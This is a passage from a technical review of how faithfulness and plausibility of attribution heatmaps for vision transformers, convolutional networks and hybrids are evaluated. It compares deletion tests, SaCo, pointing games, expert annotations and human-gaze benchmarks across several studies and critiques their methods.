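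$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\right).$$

Here $y$ is the class score, $A^k$ is channel $k$ and $Z$ is the number of cells. The ReLU function sets negative values to zero. If two channels have weights of 0.5 and −1, a cell with values of 3 and 0 gets a brightness of 1.5. A cell with values of 2 and 4 has a weighted sum of −3, so ReLU sets its brightness to zero.

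Grad-CAM suits networks that average their final tokens and apply a linear classifier, as MambaVision does. When Grad-CAM is applied to the normalised final tokens, its values before the ReLU add up to the class score, apart from the classifier's constant term. These values divide the score exactly among 49 tokens, but not among 49 regions of the image, because each token can contain information from the whole image.

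The second method, also called RISE, ignores the inside of the network. It darkens random parts of the image, records the class probability each time and averages the masks, weighted by those probabilities. With $N$ masks $M_n$, image $I$ and network $f$, the brightness of pixel $\lambda$ is

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb E[M]}\sum_{n=1}^{N}f(I\odot M_n)\,M_n(\lambda).$$

For an image with two regions, A and B, a model might give a class a probability of 0.9 with both visible, 0.8 with only A, 0.1 with only B and 0.05 with neither. The mean probability is 0.85 when A is visible and 0.5 when B is visible, so A is brighter in the RISE map. In one real example, a ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep.

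RISE runs the network thousands of times per image, and with too few masks its maps have noisy backgrounds. It has an advantage in the deletion test because it builds its maps from the same kind of damaged images that the test uses. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a linear model, when removed pixels are set to zero, RISE is one of the methods that reach the lowest possible deletion score.

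### The wafer-image audit

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* applies these tests to wafer maps, which mark every chip on a silicon disc as working or faulty. The classifier has to identify the pattern of faults, such as a ring or a scratch. The researchers resized a dataset of about 173,000 labelled maps in nine classes to 64 by 64 pixels. They trained four kinds of network from scratch with three random seeds each, then tested the heatmaps on 198 images per seed. They deleted pixels in 20 steps by setting them to zero, which is also the value of the background around a wafer.

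The explanation method for each network seemed to match its architecture. For the small Vision Transformer, it was attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers. For Swin, DenseNet (a convolutional network without attention), and a ResNet with CBAM gates, it was Grad-CAM on the final feature maps. The random-order scores in the last column come from one seed per network.

| Network and method | Macro F1 | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Deletion AUC in random order |
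|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.747 | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.480 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.792 | 0.432 | 0.480 | 0.475 |
| ResNet18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.849 | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.498 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.853 | 0.525 | 0.511 | 0.508 |

Rollout had the lowest deletion AUC in eight of the nine classes. The order of the networks stayed the same when the researchers used only the 140 images that all four classified correctly. Removing the top-ranked 10% of pixels lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.49 for the Vision Transformer but only 0.05 for the ResNet. The abstract reports an effect size above 1.1 for all three comparisons with rollout. The detailed results support this for the two convolutional networks (1.13 and 1.21) but not for Swin (about 0.95).

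On both convolutional networks, Grad-CAM's heatmaps were about as useful as a random order (last column), which is the most worrying result for anyone who uses the method in a factory. The ResNet's maps had nearly the same bright blob in the upper-left corner for all nine classes, whatever the fault looked like. Low resolution may be part of the reason, at least for Swin, whose final grid had only 2 by 2 cells on these small images, too few to trace a scratch.

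The researchers then applied the same method, RISE, to every network, and separately repeated the original deletion test using blur instead of zeros. These runs used one seed per network, so the first column differs slightly from the averages above.

| Network | Matched method, zero fill | RISE, zero fill | Matched method, blur fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
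| ResNet18 with CBAM | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

With RISE, all four networks scored about 0.1, so RISE found the pixels that mattered to the ResNet, which Grad-CAM had missed. With blur, the order largely reversed. The ResNet came first, and the Vision Transformer came third, just ahead of Swin. The researchers suggest that a blurred cluster of faulty chips still looks like a cluster, so a heatmap gains little by locating it precisely. This is plausible, but they don't report a result for random order in the blur test, so readers can't tell which maps still contained useful information.

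### How far the native-readout hypothesis holds

The audit's central idea, the native-readout hypothesis, is that an explanation method is more faithful when it reads the operations the network uses to reach its decision. By this standard, rollout is close to a Vision Transformer's own computation because it reads the attention matrices, while Grad-CAM reconstructs importance indirectly from gradients.

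To find out why rollout did well, the researchers varied two things on the same Vision Transformer. They call this a two-by-two ablation, though it has only three results:

| Source of the map | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.367 | 0.211 |
| Gradients (Grad-CAM) | 0.492 | not tested |

They attribute about 42% of rollout's lead over Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks to reading attention directly, and about 52% to combining layers. They acknowledge that this split depends on the order of the comparisons. Without the fourth result, it isn't clear whether combining layers would have helped a gradient method just as much.

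The score of 0.492 may also be an artefact. The researchers applied Grad-CAM to the last encoder layer, and the one map they show is blank. If they used that layer's output, the map had to be blank, because the classifier uses only the class token and so the gradient for every patch token is zero. Pixels in a blank map can only be ranked arbitrarily, which would explain a score so close to random order. In that case, the 42% would result from applying Grad-CAM in the wrong place and would not be evidence about gradients in general.

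The second dataset, MVTec AD, contains photographs of industrial objects and materials. The networks had to decide whether each item was defective. This time they were pretrained on ImageNet, and the researchers tested one seed on 200 images of defective items.

| Network | Matched method, deletion AUC | RISE, deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with CBAM | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 |
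| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 |

Rollout now had the worst score of the matched methods, and RISE no longer narrowed the gap between the networks, even with finer masks. The researchers suspect that pretraining gave the networks more varied internal features. A simpler explanation, which they don't test, is that a flat patch of zeros on a photograph of leather can look like damage. If so, removing the real defect creates an apparent one, and the probability of "defective" stays high whichever pixels are removed first. This would affect RISE both when it makes its maps and when they are tested, because its own masks would also look like damage.

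The order of the networks on wafers was the same at every seed, as the hypothesis predicted. The prediction that faithfulness would be unrelated to accuracy is hard to assess, because the ranking by deletion AUC is the exact reverse of the ranking by F1. Testing only images that all the networks got right doesn't remove other differences between weak and strong classifiers. Also as predicted, Swin resembled the convolutional networks on MVTec AD, where Grad-CAM beat RISE on all three networks. It wasn't possible to test whether rollout would have done worse on Swin, because Swin has no class token and no global attention matrices to multiply.

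It is unclear what counts as a native readout. In a network that averages its final feature map, Grad-CAM at that layer comes close to the classifier's own calculation, yet it failed on wafers. The grid's resolution and the mixing of information within each cell seem at least as important as how directly a method reads the network. The results support only a narrower claim, that rollout ranked the pixels of wafer maps well for one small Vision Transformer trained from scratch when removed pixels were set to zero.

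Under the audit's practical rule, Grad-CAM would be the preferred method for MambaVision, because the network has spatial feature maps and no class token. The wafer results are a reason to check any such choice against RISE and a random order, as the researchers recommend.

### When random maps score well

In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the standard measures can be used to detect a useless heatmap. They tested ten explanation methods on three Vision Transformers and three image datasets, and included maps made of random numbers. On these measures, the random maps scored about as well as several published methods and higher than some of them.

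One photograph of a bird shows how this can happen. Removing 30% of the pixels lowered the network's confidence by more than 0.9, whether an established method, raw attention or random numbers set the order of removal. The three curves were almost the same over the remaining 70%. Because removal is cumulative, the test also never measures how the low-ranked pixels affect the prediction while the rest of the image is intact.

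Wu and colleagues proposed SaCo, a measure that divides the pixels into ten equal groups by their brightness in the map and replaces one group at a time with the image's mean colour. For each pair of groups, replacing the brighter one should cause the larger drop in confidence. If it does, SaCo adds the difference in brightness to a total, and otherwise subtracts it. Dividing this total by the sum of all the differences gives a score between −1 and 1.

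For example, suppose three groups have brightness 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the confidence by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, respectively. The first group is in the right order with both others, so we add the differences in brightness, 3 and 5. The second and third are in the wrong order, so we subtract their difference, 2. Dividing by the sum of all three differences gives a score of (3 + 5 − 2)/(3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6. A random map scores zero on average.

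SaCo correlated only weakly with the existing measures, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.22. The existing measures also gave conflicting results. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image, did best when the pixels it scored highest were removed first and worst when the pixels it scored lowest were removed first.

Wu and colleagues also ran a complete two-by-two comparison of attention maps on ImageNet:

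| Map | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Attention weights with gradients | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Higher scores are better here. Combining layers raised the score, as in the wafer audit, but adding gradients raised it more. Including information about the class can therefore make a method more faithful, even though it moves the method further from what the attention blocks compute.

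SaCo also has weaknesses. It removes one group at a time, so it misses evidence that appears in two places. Multiplying every brightness value by the same number does not change the score, but a non-linear change can. Squaring the values in the example gives 36, 9 and 1, which raises the score to 0.77 although the ranking is the same. Using 20 groups instead of five lowered the score for raw attention from 0.32 to 0.14.

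Random maps do badly on some versions of the older tests. Mehri and colleagues removed patches from the input entirely and found that a random order did well on insertion but badly on deletion. Vision Transformers can recognise many images from a random selection of patches, so almost any insertion order restores the prediction quickly. A deletion order has to break the prediction, which is harder without knowing where the evidence is. Rollout's large lead over random order on wafers also came from a deletion test. A deletion score published with a random baseline is therefore more informative than an insertion score alone.

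### Images unlike the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that a photograph with black patches is unlike anything the network was trained on. When the probability falls, the test can't show whether the network lost real evidence or was disrupted by the patches themselves.

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 explanation methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images, and found that the deletion ranking changed greatly with the choice of fill. Even a linear model has this problem. Suppose it multiplies two pixels, with values of 0.9 and 0.1, by 1 and 3. Setting each pixel to zero lowers the score by 0.9 and 0.3, so the first matters more. Adding the same amount of noise to each changes the score three times as much at the second, so the second matters more. Both results are correct, because zeroing measures how much a pixel contributes to the score, while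 noise measures how sensitive the score is to changes in that pixel.

Insertion rankings changed less because of a flaw in the test. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, so the test mainly rewarded methods that quickly made the image look normal again. No fill that Picard and colleagues tested both removed information well and kept images close to normal. Networks also made confident predictions from images that contained only the fill.

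One response is to design a better fill. Picard and colleagues replace the removed pixels with a computed image that produces no activation in the network's penultimate layer, and they report a better trade-off than with existing fills. The image depends on the network, so a comparison between MambaVision and a Vision Transformer would use a different fill for each.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) proposes a more thorough solution for Vision Transformers, which is to drop the removed region's tokens so that no replacement pixels enter the network. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which transformers still classified images correctly after some of their tokens were dropped, while a ResNet-50 with masked pixels predicted plausible but wrong classes.

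Most hybrids can't leave out the tokens of a removed region, because a convolution needs a value in every cell. This is true of MambaVision, and masking tokens only inside its attention blocks would not fully remove the region either. Experimenters therefore have to choose values to fill the region, and the safest course is to repeat the test with several fills and report any disagreement.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much the removal method can change a medical result. Their network classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. A Vision Transformer processes each slice, and a second transformer combines the slices. They tested seven explanation methods on 116 scans, removing patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with black, white or the scan's minimum intensity. The fourth, attention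 masking, blocked the patch inside the transformer. The table gives the deletion scores for three of the explanation methods and for a random removal order.

| Method | Black | Minimum intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
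| HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as random order. The scores were close to one third, the probability that a three-class network would give each class with no information. The black patches had values far below any in the test scans, so they probably ruined the prediction wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the methods' scores differed clearly from random order's, which is good evidence that the black fill caused the first result.

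Poolpol and colleagues also emphasise that the ranking changed with how regions were removed. The two best heatmap methods swapped places, but their confidence intervals overlap almost completely, so the swaps may be noise. The scores for another method, GMAR, differ between two of their tables (0.412 and 0.445 for the same version and type of removal), which is another reason to ignore small gaps. The network was right on only 57% of the scans. A heatmap can be faithful to a wrong prediction, so this doesn't invalidate the test, but the results may not carry over to a stronger network.

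Another answer to the objection is to retrain the network on the damaged images, so that the damage is no longer unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues, whose benchmark Poolpol and colleagues describe, removed the highlighted pixels and retrained the network. Several methods then did little better than choosing pixels at random. But the retrained network may rely on different evidence, so the benchmark is a better test of which pixels contain useful information than of what the original network used.

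Removing pixels in random order answers part of the objection without retraining, because it damages the same number of pixels. But random removal scatters the damage, while following a heatmap usually removes compact patches, and a network may respond differently to the two. The same method's heatmap from another image would be a fairer control, because it has a similar shape but doesn't depend on the image being tested.

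### What deletion can show about one token's map

A deletion test measures how image regions affect the final prediction. A combined map, such as rollout or a sum of gradient-based maps, is usually meant to show this effect, so the test is appropriate for it. The map of one token in one attention block is meant to show where that token collected information. This map can be accurate and still fail the test, because the classifier may barely use the token or may get the same evidence through another part of the network.

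The class token in the last block of a Vision Transformer is a special case because it is the classifier's only input. Its attention map contained information about the prediction in both studies that tested it. On wafers, the map scored 0.367, against 0.480 for random order and 0.211 for rollout. On breast scans, with attention masking, it scored 0.407, against 0.512 for random order and 0.413 for rollout. Rollout, which combines layers, therefore helped a lot on wafers and not at all on breast scans. A good rollout score also doesn't validate the individual maps it combines.

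Attention maps are at a further disadvantage because they don't depend on the class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, falling behind last-layer attention. Much of Grad-CAM's lead thus came from using the class being explained. A fair test of a token's map would compare it with other maps that don't depend on the class.

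In MambaVision, masking the image region under one stage-three token can change about 80 of the 196 tokens through the convolutions alone, and more through the scans. A change in the prediction therefore can't be attributed to the one token that was bright on the map. To test the map itself, the experimenter has to intervene inside the block by removing one key from one query's softmax, with the image unchanged, and measure how much that query's update changes. This shows how much that location contributed to the token's update, whether or not the prediction depended on it.

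If someone still wants to use a single token's map to explain the prediction, the most informative control is to run the deletion test on the maps of all 196 queries in the block. If the chosen token's map scores no better than the others, any success on the test comes from something the maps share, such as a preference for the centre of the image. None of these studies ran that control or tested a network with state-space layers.

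## Comparing maps with object masks, expert annotations and human gaze

Researchers can also score a heatmap without altering the image, by comparing it with the outline of an object, a box that a doctor drew around a lesion, or a record of where people looked. Agreement with these references measures plausibility. It would test faithfulness only if researchers already knew that the network relied on the marked region, and Nishankar and colleagues point out that such ground truth is rare outside synthetic images.

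A rollout map could highlight the object even if the prediction depended mostly on the background, because rollout doesn't use the class score. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) shows rollout maps for a Vision Transformer on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. The paper concludes from these maps that the network "successfully attends" to the locations of reliable features, but the maps can't show whether the class score depended on those features.

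The same paper shows that in images of coloured digits, patches attend most to those containing the digit. A digit's shape and colour occupy the same patches, so a network that had learned only the colours could produce the same map, and no map of locations could show which cue it used. Conversely, a faithful map of the boat classifier that relies on water would score badly against a mask of the boat, because it would highlight the water.

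### Boxes, masks and chance levels

The pointing game is the simplest way to score a map against a reference. It counts a hit if the brightest pixel lies inside the object's box and ignores the rest of the map. A stricter measure, the energy-based pointing game, uses the exact outline, or mask, of the object. If $m_u$ is the map's brightness at pixel $u$, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{u\in\text{mask}}m_u}{\sum_u m_u}.$$

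Suppose one cell on the object has brightness 4, six background cells have brightness 1 each, and all other cells are dark. The map counts as a hit in the pointing game, but only 4/10 of its energy is on the object.

Both scores depend on how much of the image the reference covers. Nishankar and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object masks. The boxes around those masks covered 59% of the image on average, so a random point should land inside a box about 59% of the time. Random points did so 61% of the time. The masks covered only 18% of the image. A map spread evenly over the average box would therefore put roughly 0.18/0.59, or 31%, of its energy on the object, which is a harder baseline to beat than a random map.

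### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The benchmark compares 13 attribution methods on eight trained networks: a ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer, Swin, MaxViT, MobileViT, PVT-v2 and two versions of EfficientViT. PVT-v2 shrinks the grid of keys and values to reduce the computation that attention needs, while EfficientViT uses linear attention. For every image, the researchers explained the class the network predicted.

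Six of the methods use gradients. Saliency takes the size of the class score's gradient at each pixel, while SmoothGrad and VarGrad take the mean and the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location separately. Occlusion covers one part of the image at a time, and LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the image. Rollout and AttnLRP have scores only for the Vision Transformer.

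The table gives the percentage of images on which the brightest pixel fell inside the object's box. It omits PVT-v2 and the smaller EfficientViT.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S | MobileViT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 82 | 65 | 62 | 58 | 90 | 66 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92 | 64 | 66 | 62 | 90 | 90 |
| Input × gradient | 86 | 64 | 67 | 56 | 88 | 64 |
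| SmoothGrad | 97 | 85 | 79 | 70 | 92 | 92 |
| VarGrad | 98 | 76 | 71 | 68 | 90 | 92 |
| GradientSHAP | 92 | 70 | 73 | 65 | 88 | 84 |
| Grad-CAM | 98 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 97 | 49 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 56 |
| Rollout | – | 64 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | – | 83 | – | – | – | – |
| Occlusion | 95 | 76 | 78 | 66 | 92 | 88 |
| RISE | 82 | 73 | 68 | 70 | 90 | 78 |
| LIME | 94 | 87 | 86 | 80 | 90 | 90 |

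Rollout's 64% is hardly better than the 61% for random points. With 1,000 images, its standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. Grad-CAM looks nearly perfect on five of the six networks in the table, including MaxViT and MobileViT. The results are less favorable with the exact masks. This table shows the percentage of each map's energy that falls on the object, which the researchers computed only for the methods based on gradients or Grad-CAM.

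| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S | MobileViT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 44 | 30 | 29 | 28 | 46 | 38 |
| Input × gradient | 44 | 31 | 31 | 29 | 46 | 39 |
| SmoothGrad | 46 | 40 | 37 | 38 | 44 | 45 |
| VarGrad | 58 | 40 | 39 | 44 | 55 | 57 |
| Grad-CAM | 58 | 56 | 51 | 60 | 55 | 27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 51 | 44 | 50 | 43 | 51 | 30 |

On MobileViT, Grad-CAM's peak was always in the box, but 45% of its energy was off the object. VarGrad did equally well on MobileViT by this measure, and it matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Coarse grids explain part of the energy that falls outside objects. Swin and MaxViT both end in a 7×7 grid, so each cell of a Grad-CAM map covers 32×32 pixels and extends past the edges of most objects. MambaVision's Grad-CAM maps would have the same problem.

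Grad-CAM did worst on EfficientViT. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to linear attention, which lets every location draw on the whole image. On 20 images, they found that the strength of EfficientViT's final features varied much less across the grid than that of Swin's. But MaxViT also mixes information across the whole image, and Grad-CAM scored 100% on it, so global mixing can't be the whole explanation.

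The methods' ranking on one network poorly predicted their ranking on another. Across all pairs of networks, the mean rank correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Between the ResNet and the larger EfficientViT, it was only 0.17. Some of this disagreement may be noise. MobileViT's scores all lie between 88% and 100%, so a few images can change a method's rank.

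### Stability and faithfulness in the same benchmark

Rollout was the most stable method on the Vision Transformer. The researchers added slight noise to each image three times and recorded the largest relative change in the map. This was 0.09 for rollout, 0.19 for RISE and 0.70 for SmoothGrad, compared with 1.94 for Grad-CAM and 17.2 for Grad-CAM++. The three most stable methods also produced the three flattest maps. A nearly uniform map has little detail that could change with the image, so rollout's stability isn't a reason to trust it.

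Grad-CAM++ was unstable because it divides by a quantity that can come close to zero. In a separate run on 100 images, it produced blank maps for MaxViT on 78. That is hard to reconcile with its 80% score in the pointing game, although the second run used a different implementation. Plain Grad-CAM's stability score on the Vision Transformer also changed between the runs, from 1.94 to 0.27, so these scores aren't comparable across different software.

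The benchmark also has two measures of faithfulness, but neither differed significantly between methods. The first, faithfulness correlation, compares the brightness of random sets of pixels with the effect of changing them. Its averages all lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and there was no evidence that the methods differed (p = 0.57). The second, faithfulness estimate, changes pixels in steps. Its differences narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

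Even so, results on the second measure show how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. On MaxViT, Grad-CAM hit the box on every image but had a faithfulness estimate of −0.09. Saliency hit the box less often than a random point would, yet its estimate of 0.31 was the highest in the benchmark. This is weak evidence that saliency is faithful to MaxViT, but a good reason not to choose a method by how often it hits the box.

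The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so differences between them may come from size as well as architecture. The researchers ran everything with one random seed and did not ask people to judge the maps. They also had no baseline that always highlights the centre of the image.

According to the paper, every measure used all 1,000 images. But for PVT-v2, MaxViT, MobileViT and the two EfficientViTs, 53 of the 55 box scores are even percentages. With 1,000 images, about half should be odd, whereas a test on 50 images could produce only even ones. If the researchers did use 50 images for these networks, a score of 90% would have a standard error of about four points, and many of the differences between methods would mean little. The per-image results, which they plan to release, should show how many images were used.

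### Expert annotations of medical images

In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of map with boxes drawn by medical experts. They used a standard Vision Transformer on four tasks: finding polyps in the colon, tumours in breast MRI, inflammation of the oesophagus, and abnormalities such as fractures or implants in bone X-rays. The experts marked the diseased region in 50 images for each task.

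The researchers trained four versions of the network per task. One started from random weights, and the other three started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, one with class labels and two without, using DINO and MAE. The attention map was the class token's row of attention weights in the last block. They compared it with Grad-CAM and with a method by Chefer and colleagues that passes relevance and gradients back through all the layers.

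They scored the maps with the pointing game and with overlap. For overlap, they drew the smallest box around the brightest 5% of pixels, then divided the area it shared with the expert's box by the total area the two boxes covered. A score of 1 means the boxes are identical.

| Task and starting weights | Accuracy (%) | Hits, Grad-CAM (%) | Hits, attention (%) | Hits, Chefer (%) | Overlap, attention | Overlap, Chefer |
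|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps, random | 96.0 | 64 | 96 | 54 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Polyps, labels | 99.7 | 38 | 36 | 54 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Polyps, DINO | 99.6 | 76 | 68 | 86 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Polyps, MAE | 99.6 | 56 | 96 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Breast, random | 74.6 | 4 | 18 | 12 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Breast, labels | 78.9 | 0 | 30 | 28 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Breast, DINO | 78.5 | 10 | 52 | 40 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
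| Breast, MAE | 79.8 | 12 | 36 | 36 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Oesophagus, random | 69.3 | 88 | 98 | 72 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Oesophagus, labels | 85.3 | 80 | 88 | 92 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Oesophagus, DINO | 85.0 | 72 | 96 | 90 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Oesophagus, MAE | 85.5 | 52 | 82 | 80 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Bones, random | 70.2 | 30 | 40 | 34 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Bones, labels | 80.6 | 56 | 94 | 94 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Bones, DINO | 81.0 | 78 | 90 | 86 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
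| Bones, MAE | 82.2 | 30 | 76 | 68 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Attention maps had more hits than Grad-CAM in 14 of the 16 cases. They had more hits than the Chefer method in ten cases, the same number in two and fewer in four, three of which were on polyps. The Chefer method scored highest on overlap for all 12 pretrained networks. Chung and colleagues therefore suggest using attention maps to find the single most important location and the Chefer method for everything else. With 50 images per task, a gap of four percentage points is only two images, so the hit results are less convincing than the overlap results, which are consistent across networks.

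A map can score well on hits but badly on overlap because a single stray bright patch stretches the box around the brightest pixels. If the bright pixels exactly fill an expert's box of 40 by 40 pixels, but a stray patch to one side extends the map's box to 40 by 160, the overlap drops from 1 to 0.25. Such patches may be one reason attention maps overlapped less with the experts' boxes.

Pretraining changed the maps a great deal even when it barely affected accuracy. The three pretrained polyp networks were each correct more than 99% of the time, but their attention peaks fell inside the box on 36%, 68% and 96% of the images. A doctor who judged these networks by their maps would rate them very differently, although they were almost equally accurate.

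The oesophagus network trained from random weights is an even clearer warning. It had the lowest accuracy of the four and detected only 61% of diseased cases, yet its attention peak fell inside the expert's box on 98% of the images. If the 50 images were typical, the network classified about 20 of them as healthy, even though its map highlighted the disease in nearly all of them. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that large boxes inflate scores on the oesophagus and bone images, and recommend that future studies use exact outlines. They don't report how often a random or central point would have fallen inside the boxes.

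They also caution that expert annotations can favour the wrong method if the network relies on a spurious cue. On breast MRI, Grad-CAM agreed with the experts' boxes far less than the other methods did, but it did better than last-layer attention in the deletion test by Poolpol and colleagues. The networks and the ways of applying Grad-CAM differed, so this doesn't prove that the two tests conflict, but neither result can be used in place of the other.

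### A chest X-ray method without expert annotations

In the master's thesis *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Šula (2026) tries to improve GenAtt, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, by adding a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites each token as a combination of a few features chosen from tens of thousands. Some of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as text printed over an image.

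For each patch, the method multiplies each feature's strength by the gradient of the class score with respect to that feature, then adds up the products. Patches with unusually high totals get more weight in the attention matrices, and patches with unusually low totals get less. Šula tested this on chest X-rays (COVID-19, other pneumonia or healthy), endoscopy images and ImageNet photographs. As a control, Šula shuffled the autoencoder's features, which kept their statistics but destroyed their meaning. The table gives the SaCo score, which is higher when patches that are brighter on the map have larger effects on the prediction.

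| Images | GenAtt | With features | With shuffled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| Endoscopy | 0.504 | 0.656 | 0.567 |
| ImageNet | 0.250 | 0.337 | 0.242 |

The real features gave the best result on all three datasets and all three measures of faithfulness, although one of the nine improvements was not statistically significant. Šula chose the settings using separate validation images, so the gains are unlikely to come from tuning on the test set. The results therefore support the claim that the new maps are more faithful than GenAtt's.

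Šula's thesis does not show that the maps find disease more accurately. Šula writes in one caption that example X-rays show "improved localization of disease-relevant regions", but did not compare the maps with radiologists' annotations or test them with doctors. If the classifier relies partly on something irrelevant, such as hospital-specific artefacts, a more faithful map should show more of it and could therefore agree less with a radiologist.

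### Gaze as a reference

Eye-tracking studies record the points where people look in an image, then smooth them into a heatmap. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes comparing human fixations with rollout or Grad-CAM maps as a popular approach. This measures whether the map resembles where people look. The reason a map highlights a region can differ from the reason people look there, and people also look at things that don't help them name an object.

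A map that favours the centre of the image is again an important baseline. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), such a map predicted gaze well and resembled the map of the best of four trained models. Its correlations with the four models' maps ranged from 0.21 to 0.55, and all four models still predicted gaze beyond what it explained. Without this baseline, a gaze score could mostly reflect where photographers place their subjects.

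The choice of measure can also determine the conclusion. A common one, similarity, scales both maps to sum to 1 and adds up the smaller of the two values at each location:

$$\mathrm{SIM}=\sum_u\min(s_u,g_u).$$

Two fairly flat maps always overlap a lot, so their similarity is high even if their brighter areas are unrelated. For example, in an image with four cells, a gaze map of (0.28, 0.22, 0.28, 0.22) and a model map of (0.28, 0.28, 0.22, 0.22) have a similarity of 0.94, close to the maximum of 1, but a correlation of zero.

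*Bridging Human and Model Attention* compares a Vision Transformer, convolutional networks and Vision Mamba on birds, chest X-rays and emotional faces, using human gaze only for evaluation. On natural images, Vision Mamba's maps overlapped almost completely with the regions people looked at, but had almost no linear correlation with gaze. The maps agreed much better with gaze on medical images.

These differences are difficult to attribute to the architectures because the researchers used Grad-CAM and two related methods for the convolutional networks but separate relevance methods for the transformer and for Vision Mamba. Despite the word "attention" in the paper's title, none of these maps shows plain attention weights or the implicit matrix of a state-space scan.

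### Filtering rollout to match gaze

Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, argue that attention is a useful explanation once the noise has been filtered out. Their method, RFEM, changes rollout in three steps:

1. Multiply the attention matrices across layers separately for each head, instead of averaging the heads first.
2. For each head, calculate the mean and standard deviation of the resulting values. Set values to 1 if they are at least $K$ standard deviations above the mean, and to 0 otherwise.
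3. Add up the heads' filtered maps, giving each head a weight equal to its highest value before filtering.

For example, if a head's values have a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.004, $K=1$ keeps only values of at least 0.009. A second version, RFEM-Class, multiplies the attention weights by their gradients before the first step, so the map depends on the class.

The researchers tested both on a Vision Transformer with two datasets. MexCulture contains photographs of Mexican buildings. For 284 of them, it includes gaze maps from people trying to identify the architectural style. SALICON contains everyday scenes, and its reference maps come from people moving a mouse pointer over the image, as a substitute for eye tracking. In the table, higher scores are better for every metric except deletion AUC.

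| Measure | MexCulture: rollout | RFEM | RFEM-Class | SALICON: rollout | RFEM | RFEM-Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to human map | 0.647 | 0.661 | 0.667 | 0.647 | 0.704 | 0.716 |
| Correlation with human map | 0.410 | 0.450 | 0.489 | 0.550 | 0.603 | 0.676 |
| Deletion AUC | 0.345 | 0.323 | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.323 | 0.321 |
| Insertion AUC | 0.848 | 0.867 | 0.878 | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.518 |

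On MexCulture, filtering improved agreement with gaze and slightly lowered the deletion AUC. Adding gradients lowered the AUC further. On SALICON, the maps became clearly more similar to the human ones, but the deletion and insertion scores hardly changed. So a method can make a map more similar to human maps without making it noticeably more faithful.

Ayyar and colleagues argue that plausibility should take precedence over other criteria, because maps are meant for people and plausibility measures still give insight into the model's decisions. The first reason is sound if the aim is a map that people find easy to read. Their results don't establish the second, because a score computed from a map and a gaze recording doesn't test the model.

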